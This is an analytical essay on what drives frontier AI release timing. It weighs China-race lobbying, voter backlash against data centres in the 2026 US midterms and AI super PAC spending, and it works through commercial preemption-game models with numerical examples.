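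California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 bears more directly on release dates, because it would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which said that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their state representatives. An investor was thus encouraging voters to fear losing to China and to press politicians to act on that fear. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but it's hard to attribute his veto to the China argument. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, opponents of the bill also relied widely on ordinary economic arguments about innovation.

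According to the same article, Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Some companies and investors now pay for election campaigns as well. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their position when he brings up China. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works.

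Neither remark is strong evidence. Andreessen has an interest in seeming persuasive, and lobbyists spend a lot of money on messages that fail. Officials have also rejected the argument. In July 2021, Joe Biden's executive order on competition said that tolerating monopolies at home was not the answer to foreign ones. At the time, the Chinese government was tightening competition enforcement against its own technology companies, which made the American industry's case harder to make.

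In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The argument works only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, regulation slows developers down a lot, and the resulting speed makes the country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a temporary burst of speed may gain a country little.

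He thinks the argument persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories, but adds that it also satisfies a public already "primed to see competition everywhere". This is a weaker claim than saying companies created the public's attitude. If people were already inclined to see a contest, lobbyists only had to draw their attention to one. A flaw in the argument also doesn't show that the people who make it are insincere.

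### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the same pattern in Congress. She studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then read the testimony for recurring ideas, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes.

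Industry witnesses, and then senators, often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, head of Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. William Dally of Nvidia asked them to weigh safety and security concerns against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

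Leach reads this as senators adopting an argument the industry had already made, but the order of the quotations doesn't support her very well. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and Dally and Gupta testified at the third and the fifth. The industry witnesses Leach quotes from the first hearing talked about protecting innovation and small companies, not about China. Coons may have heard the China argument from lobbyists beforehand, or he may have come to it on his own.

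Thematic analysis can't settle this, because it shows which ideas people shared at the hearings but not what they believed beforehand. Leach also gives examples without counting how often each side raised a theme first. The number of witnesses is uncertain too, since the paper puts it at 21 in one place and implies 16 in another. The hearings do show that industry witnesses had unusual access, and that at least one senator, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed the pause experts had asked for as something that wouldn't happen.

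### From OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan

Written requests make it easier to trace an idea from a company into government. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on March 13, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri quotes it. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Google replied the same day and also described a global competition that policy would decide.

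The administration's plan, published that July, opens with the "race to achieve global dominance" and calls for faster approval of AI infrastructure, more government purchasing, fewer regulatory barriers and pressure against state AI laws. The first two proposals closely resemble OpenAI's requests on data centres and government use. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the plan depicts a contest with one finish line and one winner. OpenAI had presented it the same way.

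OpenAI appears to have echoed official policy rather than written it. Trump had commissioned the plan in an executive order of January 23, which already made it American policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance". OpenAI therefore knew the government's position when it wrote, and any competent lobbyist would have used the government's language.

The plan's wording also differs from OpenAI's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours a harder line on Beijing, counts only two mentions of China in the plan and complains that it lacks geopolitical perspective. Officials copying from OpenAI would presumably have named China more often. Describing a race for dominance while barely mentioning China suits companies, including Nvidia, that want to sell American technology everywhere at least as well as it suits OpenAI.

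Companies may still have shaped the plan, though less through their submissions than through officials who came from the industry. On the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks was an investor in several AI companies, and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen Horowitz. If these officials already held such views when they took office, companies did not need to persuade them with submissions.

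### Sincere belief and real competition

Defenders of the race frame can reply that many of its advocates are sincere. Werner finds that the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest, and she herself believes the technology is too powerful to let a rival lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind such beliefs. According to this reasoning, once AI can do most AI research, a small lead keeps growing, and the leader can eventually turn it into military superiority that no rival can counter. Someone who accepts this has good reason to care who is first, regardless of any financial interest in AI companies.

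Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it is to tell belief from financial interest. After leaving OpenAI, he wrote a widely read essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China. He then started an investment fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies, which benefit if governments and investors accept his argument. But someone who sincerely believed that argument would also invest this way.

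Snyder's theory allows for many sincere advocates, because blowback means that people come to believe a story first told to persuade others. But this makes the theory harder to disprove, since cynical and sincere advocates both seem to confirm it.

China does compete. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races* summarises a commentary by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that Chinese companies are racing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop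 it. All this supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrow claim about superintelligence, but not the broader idea that companies invented the competition.

Talk of a race may also help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative of a race takes hold. An American official could then point to a real race that American talk had helped to cause.

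Finally, a claim that serves someone's interests can still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. The seller's interest is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The strategic case for an American lead should be judged by what rival states could do with a lead.

### Telling persuasion from agreement

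An advocate's sincerity is easiest to test when acting on the belief would cost the advocate money. Meta paid for warnings that China might overtake America while publishing the weights of its best models, which Chinese developers could download. It seems Meta didn't take its own warning very seriously. Meta could answer that free American models keep the world from relying on Chinese ones, so the case is suggestive at best. A chip maker that lobbied for tighter limits on its own exports would be much more convincing evidence of sincerity. Private messages between executives would also help, because executives have less reason to exaggerate to each other.

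Showing that a company persuaded an official requires knowing what the official thought before the meeting. Successive drafts of the Action Plan would help. If a proposal appeared only after March 13, in a form that only OpenAI had suggested, influence would be the natural explanation. Finding the proposal in the February draft would suggest that officials already agreed with the company.

The public is easier to study, because advertisements reach some places and not others. If a group runs television advertisements about China in ten cities, and support for faster AI development rises there but not in similar cities without the advertisements, they probably changed people's minds. If support rises everywhere in the week when DeepSeek releases a strong model, people are more likely to be reacting to the release or to news coverage of it. Voters who take cues from their leaders should also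 change their views when their leaders do. If Republicans had become more supportive of government reviews of new models only after Trump signed his order on them, they would have been following him, and the order could hardly have been a response to pressure from them.

So far, the case that companies created a mass demand to race is weaker than the case that they cultivated officials. Nearly a decade after the story of a race took hold, only a minority of Americans in Pew's survey put a high value on leading in AI. The reported calls from technology leaders were enough to get Trump to postpone the order on model reviews, with no need for mass demand. But he had been talking about a race for more than a year, so the callers may only have reminded him of what he already thought.

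## The view that voters hold developers back

The companies that warned about China were also building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. American voters turned sharply against these data centres in 2026. According to the view that voters hold developers back, domestic politics now slows AI more than it speeds it up, so a president has more to fear from seeming to side with the industry than from falling behind a foreign rival.

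In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a specialist on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He expects lost jobs, hacking and surveillance to affect voters personally, and doubts that near-zero federal regulation can last once they are angry. But he considers a "draconian pause" just as unsustainable, and thinks Americans won't accept their military losing its technological edge. He therefore expects stricter rules but continued international competition.

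AI policy had no effect on the 2024 election, as McGuire concedes. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first national vote it could plausibly have affected.

### Four ways to slow a developer

Legislation can require developers to finish certain tests before a launch, as California's vetoed bill of 2024 would have done. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, by McGuire's count, though some dealt only with matters such as disclosure. A federal law is much harder to pass. It has to get through both houses of Congress and escape a veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes, so a minority of senators can block it even when most voters want it.

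Liability works through the courts. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model does has a reason to test for longer, whether or not any law sets a date. Voters have some indirect influence over liability, since they elect most state attorneys general and sit on juries. California's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety is one liability case. The midterms provide hardly any evidence about this kind of influence.

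Local refusal limits a developer's resources. A council, a state regulator or voters in a referendum can deny a data centre land, water, gas or electricity.

Politicians may also fear being seen to help the industry. A governor who would once have sped up a permit might let it wait, and a president might hesitate to waive a safety review. This can happen without any new law, and it can begin well before an election.

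### What voters told the exit polls

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same 56% as answering about "AI and data centers", which is a broader subject. A voter worried about her job might say that AI mattered to her vote without caring whether a data centre is built near her town.

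In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

Yet an NBC poll in October had found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the two results are compatible. Voters in the October poll had to name a single top issue, and the most common answer was the cost of living, which includes the electricity prices that people blame on data centres. In the exit poll, voters rated how much data centres mattered, and could rate other issues highly too. The 56% in the exit poll suggests that a candidate could lose votes by championing a data centre, though very few people seem to have chosen a candidate for that reason alone, given the 3% in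 October.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from a separate exit poll that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. The issue did not matter enough to those voters to change their vote.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, of whom 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Among these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the local Democrat for the House and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects Democrats disliking data centres, but it doesn't show that the issue changed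 anyone's vote. Some people may have liked a Democratic candidate first and then adopted her view of data centres.

Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding only one thing. The Free Press Journal counted 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly, and Reason puts the industry's wins at two. Ohio had 21 of the measures. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes. The results probably overstate how likely a typical town would be to vote for restrictions, because the votes took place only where opponents had already got a question onto the ballot.

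Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which doesn't fit this view. Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less to attack. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult districts were more willing to campaign on the issue.

### Politicians who changed their minds

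In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost anyway to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

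Voters seem to have changed Abbott's position. Opposition to data centres rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, and Abbott reversed himself during that rise, with an election ahead of him. Donald Trump, who was not on the ballot, kept praising data centres. The two men would have had less reason to differ in this way if they had been acting on briefings or private convictions.

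Campaign money didn't reliably prevent such shifts. Leading the Future, the largest campaign group seeking light regulation of AI, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida. Donalds ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

The election also gave politicians a reason to doubt that talk of racing China wins votes. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who co-chairs a Washington firm's technology practice, said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, also quote Alex Bores, a New York Democrat and AI regulator, who called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Joynes's remark is stronger evidence because she works for the side that had relied on the China message. Still, people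 on a losing side often blame the message, and she had no experimental evidence that a different one would have worked better.

So far, these politicians have changed their positions on buildings and state rules. Showing that fear of voters delayed a model would require a case in which an official withheld a favour the developer needed for its launch.

### What the campaign groups bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. A super PAC is a campaign committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate its advertising with a candidate. Leading the Future wants a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. By the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given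 $12.5 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Published totals for both networks vary widely. Leading the Future reported $25 million of income for the first three months of the year to the FEC (2026), the federal regulator of campaign money. The most comparable spending figure in the filings is independent expenditure, which is money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project, puts Leading the Future's at $37.3 million. This is consistent with the sum of two other reported figures, $27.38 million in primaries (from TechCrunch, relayed in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*) and about $10 million in the general election.

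| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stronger safeguards |
| Total spending, as NDTV Profit reports it | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (the group's own figure) |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The $54 million figure is higher, probably because it includes spending that federal independent expenditures leave out, such as running costs and money for the Florida governor's race. Public First's own total is harder to reconcile with the filings. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that White's tracker counts $79 million of spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves only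 about $42 million for Public First and all the others.

The filings may also hide where the money went. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's two party arms paid for services through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The allegation concerns how the committees used the money and casts little doubt on the totals in the filings.

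Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Leading the Future's win rate overstates its influence on who got elected, because it spread its money over many candidates in safe seats, several of whom had little record on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed filings and race ratings a few days before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

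A group might back a sure winner to gain access to her later, and that access could still help it block a bill, but the group can't count on her vote. Transformer's *Think Big*, which tracks the filings of Leading the Future's Democratic arm, shows $1.13 million in support of Ben McAdams of Utah. McAdams has since called for federal "guardrails" and said that AI could "destroy our kids".

In competitive general elections, the group spent the most on a candidate who lost. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Republicans across the country lost seats they had expected to keep, so the data centres may have had little to do with her defeat.

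Bores's defeat is the best-known result on the other side. He had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and in June he finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him. Public First reportedly spent about $15 million for him, although Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies closer to $13 million.

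The industry had shown that it could help defeat a leading regulator. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in that primary were not choosing between faster and slower AI. The victory also cost the industry donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said he would not give again.

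Both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). An industry group has an obvious reason not to draw attention to an unpopular industry. Public First's avoidance of the subject is more surprising, since a group that thought voters were desperate for a slower pace would presumably have campaigned on it.

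### War, prices and the president

The Democrats didn't need AI as an issue to win. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". In its exit poll, most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration measures went too far and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. Voters who said their finances had got worse since 2024 favoured Democrats, and there were more such voters than in the previous election. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue.

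When one party leads on nearly everything, people can make almost any issue look decisive. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, said it was "wish-casting" to describe the vote as an AI election. He has an interest in saying so, but campaigners against the industry have just as strong an interest in claiming the win.

Even a vote entirely about data centres wouldn't have been about release dates. When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. A company can deal with many of these complaints by using less water, paying for its own power lines or building somewhere else.

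OpenAI seems to have read the result this way. Within days of the election, it announced a "community compact" and promised to change how it builds data centres, which it now calls "compute campuses", according to *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026). The promise may make construction slower or more expensive, but OpenAI can keep it without delaying the release of any finished model.

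CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres, so some of the anger at data centres is presumably anger at AI itself. A data centre may be the only part of AI that a town can vote against. If so, making data centres use water better won't satisfy everyone. But people who think AI is harmful may want it taxed, kept away from children or banned from their workplaces, none of which would require developers to release it later. A few candidates did ask for something closer to a limit on the pace of AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency to regulate AI.

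### From a gas pipeline to a training run

Data centres still affect developers' schedules, whatever voters meant by opposing them. Project Jupiter, a campus planned in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, shows how a decision in one state might affect when a model is released. The 2.45-gigawatt campus is part of the Stargate infrastructure programme and is meant to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating its own electricity with natural gas fuel cells.

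The site's fuel cells need gas, but state regulators blocked a pipeline that would have supplied it, according to The Week's *Data centers*. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reports that in July the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that supply problems could delay the project by a year or two. On September 24 Oracle sent the site's developer a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control prevent it from fulfilling a contract. The pipeline's new expected date is February 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*. The fuel cells also needed an air permit, and the state's environment department had until November 23 to decide on it.

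The Jupiter campus was supposed to open in 2028. Oracle has said that its notice does not by itself establish a delay, so it is uncertain whether the campus will open late. If it does, OpenAI will have less computing power in 2028 than it planned, but no public schedule ties the campus to a particular model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run takes 100 days on the computers OpenAI expected to have. With 20% fewer computers, the same run would take 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 days, and the model could be 25 days late. OpenAI might avoid the delay by renting computers elsewhere, training a smaller model, or using computers from its other work. If it used computers that serve customers, it might make the limited release on time but delay the general release.

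Voter opposition is also only one cause of data centre delays. The Week lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, weak grids and slow permits alongside community opposition. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term. A bank or turbine maker can delay a data centre even if local residents support it. In the New Mexico case, regulators made the decision about the pipeline, possibly for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

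A moratorium in Texas would be a much bigger test, because the state accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data centre capacity due by 2030. Analysts in The Free Press Journal think projects might move to other states. If enough states refused them, developers would have to look abroad, and Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build there. Voters could then reduce the racing effort of the whole industry, but with a long lag, because a county that turns away a data centre in 2026 mostly limits the models of 2028 and later.

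## The view that rivalry between companies sets the dates

On the commercial view, developers release models when they expect to win the most customers and impress the most investors, and the rival they watch most closely is usually another American company. On this view, release dates have little to do with voters or with China. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Local opposition to data centres may limit the models of 2028, but it can't explain why those two releases came so close together.

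If this view is right, nationalist opinion could rise or fall sharply without changing a release date. A politician could still change the date, but only with a reward or threat that is large by commercial standards.

### The preemption game

Economists study this kind of timing with a preemption game, a model in which each player gains by waiting but loses if a rival moves first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this model to two AI developers. It is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete".

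Both developers start work at the same time, and each chooses when to release. Their models improve with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A better model is worth more to customers and does less harm to society. Money earned later is worth less. The first to release takes more than half the market, because customers build their software around its model and find it costly to switch.

A developer that releases at time *t* earns *e*^(−*rt*) × *q*(*t*) × *s*, where *r* is the discount rate, *q* is the model's quality and *s* is the developer's share of the market. In Qi's numerical illustration, *q* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*), so quality climbs from 0 towards 1. The discount rate is 10% per unit of time, and the first mover gets 70% of the market. The units of time are abstract and don't correspond to months or years. The reasoning then goes as follows:

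1. A developer with no rival waits until further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. That happens at 2.40, when quality has reached 91%.
2. A developer that has already lost the race to be first has no reason to hurry, so it also waits until 2.40. Its 30% of the market is worth 0.21.
3. Going first with a very poor model earns less than that. But by 0.38, when quality is only 32%, going first is also worth 0.21.
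4. After 0.38, each developer would rather lead than follow. Neither can safely wait, because each expects the other to jump in just before it.

The best date for society, counting the harm, is 2.64. A developer without a rival would also ignore the harm, but it would still wait until 2.40. At these numbers, almost 90% of the haste comes from fear of the rival and the rest from indifference to harm.

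Qi also tests several remedies. A tax equal to the harm a model does would move the date from 0.38 to 0.78, which is still far too early. A minimum quality standard could move it all the way to 2.64. Promises to wait work only if each developer can see the other keeping them. As an example of a failed promise, Qi cites Anthropic's pledge to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

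### Which assumptions carry the result

The date depends most on the size of the first mover's share. If it is 55% instead of 70%, the same formula gives a date of about 1.05. The number of rivals also affects the date. With a third developer, it falls to about 0.17, so new American start-ups could hasten releases even without added pressure from China.

Qi also assumes that better models are safer. Extra weeks of testing and repair probably make a model safer, but extra training can make it more dangerous. OpenAI classed Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk because it was so capable. If a developer uses the delay to make its model more powerful, society may gain much less from waiting than Qi's formula implies.

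Two of Qi's conclusions don't follow from the model. The first is that both developers release together at 0.38. If they did, they would split the market and earn 0.15 each, but either could earn 0.21 by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.40. The model therefore predicts one early release and one late one. Qi nevertheless cites clusters of releases as confirmation, especially four frontier models said to have come out within six days in November 2025, although the dates Qi lists run from November 12 to 24.

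The second is that a compulsory waiting period makes matters worse. Qi argues that developers would stop work earlier to join the queue, and so release poorer models on the same date. But in the algebra, the wait reduces the value of leading and of following by the same proportion, so the two still become equal at 0.38. Developers would therefore finish their models when they would have anyway, and a compulsory 30-day government review would delay a release by 30 days.

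### When it pays to let the rival go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two developers who don't know whether their models are safe. Each can release its model now and find out, or spend the first of two periods testing it privately. If a model turns out to be unsafe, its developer withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

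Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its developer 4.5. A developer that releases without testing loses 0.1 on average, since 0.8 − (0.2 × 4.5) = −0.1. Suppose also that testing finds every fault and the chance that both models are safe is 72%. These numbers are invented, but the formulas are from the paper.

If the first mover keeps 70% of the market in the second period, its extra 20 points of market share are worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. This gain exceeds the expected loss, so both developers release untested, even though both would earn more if both tested first. If the first mover keeps only 55%, the gain is 0.036 and both wait to test.

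At 60%, the gain is 0.072. A developer wouldn't release untested on its own, because it would lose 0.1. But if its rival is about to release, the two would share the early market and its losses, and its expected loss would be only 0.05. Each developer therefore rushes or waits depending on what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in such cases to the "fear of missing out". A president might start a race here without offering either company anything, by convincing each that the other was about to release.

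Competition can also slow developers down. When private tests are poor and the two AI models are built in similar ways, a developer can learn a lot by watching what happens to its rival's release. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first. Qi's model leaves this out because its developers have nothing to learn from each other.

The two theories together could explain almost any release date after the fact, since an early release could be called preemption and a late one a company's choice to let its rival find the faults. Testing the commercial view properly would require knowing beforehand how much a first mover gains and how good companies' tests are at finding faults.

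### Adding a politician to the race

A simpler invented example shows how much political pressure it takes to move a release date. Two developers have working models that improve each month until month 7, after which further delay isn't worth it. The first to release gets 60% of the market.

| Month of release | Value of the whole market | Value of going first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 |
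| 3 | 70 | 42 |
| 4 | 80 | 48 |
| 5 | 85 | 51 |
| 6 | 88 | 52.8 |
| 7 | 90 | 54 |

A developer that releases second waits until month 7 and earns 40% of 90, or 36. If both waited until month 7 and released together, each would earn 45. But either could earn 52.8 by releasing alone in month 6, so the other would want to release in month 5, and so on. The first release moves earlier until month 2, when leading and following are worth the same.

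Suppose the government offers a contract worth 6 points to whichever company releases first. Going first in month 1 is then worth 36, and the release moves from month 2 to month 1. A bigger contract would not bring the release any earlier, because neither company has a working model before month 1. If the government gives 6 points to both companies, the release stays in month 2, because the money adds equally to the value of leading and following. Patriotic praise for the whole industry would not change the date for the same reason.

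Suppose any company that releases before month 7 faces a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or angry voters.

| Political reward or penalty | First release |
|---|---|
| None | Month 2 |
| 6 points for the first to release | Month 1 |
| 6 points to both companies | Month 2 |
| Penalty of 6 for an early release | Month 3 |
| Penalty of 12 | Month 4, or month 7 if each trusts the other to wait |
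| Penalty of 18 | Month 7 |

With a penalty of 12, a company that breaks the agreement and releases in month 6 earns 40.8, less than the 45 it would earn by waiting with its rival. The penalty is therefore enough to keep a company waiting if it expects its rival to wait too, but not if it expects its rival to cheat.

Six points is a sixth of what each company earns in this example. The blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A sixth of that is $2.8 billion a quarter, and a compliment or a single contract is unlikely to be worth that much.

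### Customers and the stock market

Anthropic's preparations to go public offer unusually direct evidence of what a developer gains from a new model. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it published a version in late October. The draft calls for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that depends this heavily on recent models can't go long without releasing a new one.

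The same evidence, however, fits the preemption game poorly. Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and none of the leading American developers has stayed ahead for long. If customers leave as soon as a better or cheaper model appears, the first company to release doesn't keep much of the market. Companies are then under pressure to release often, and going first matters less. A company can also cut prices instead of hurrying a release, as Anthropic did in September when it made its Opus models 20% cheaper.

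Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it published its prospectus in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. It has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it needed to show growth more than it needed money.

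Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down compared with less cautious rivals. It also warns that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of there, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning shows that Anthropic has cut a test short. On thezvi's reading, the company won't slow its releases alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. One would expect this position from a developer that believes it is in a preemption game.

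AI companies also raced to sell shares. Analysts argued that the first to list could have a decisive advantage, because investors might not want two large offerings at once (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 and see how the market receives Anthropic, much like the developer in the Toulouse paper who lets a rival go first.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, calls it the company's answer to Astra and possibly its last big release before the share sale. The share sale may well explain the date. But the release also came six days after the midterm elections, so its timing would also fit the view that Anthropic had been waiting for the vote.

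### Three tests without an obvious government role

On May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI billed its event as a spring update, but Google had published its conference date months earlier, and OpenAI could have chosen almost any other week. The text version of GPT-4o began to reach users on the day of the event, while most customers waited until September for the new voice feature. If OpenAI wanted to act before Google, it mainly needed to hold a demonstration before the conference and could finish the product later.

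The release of GPT-5.2 is better evidence, because OpenAI's earlier plan for it was reported. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on major tests. On December 1, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company faced a "code red". He asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed projects such as advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Sun (2025) relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and moved it up to December 9. The model came out on December 11.

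Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave a different account, saying the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had worked on the model for many months, and outside testers had used it for several weeks. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) points out that OpenAI must therefore have finished the model before Altman's memo.

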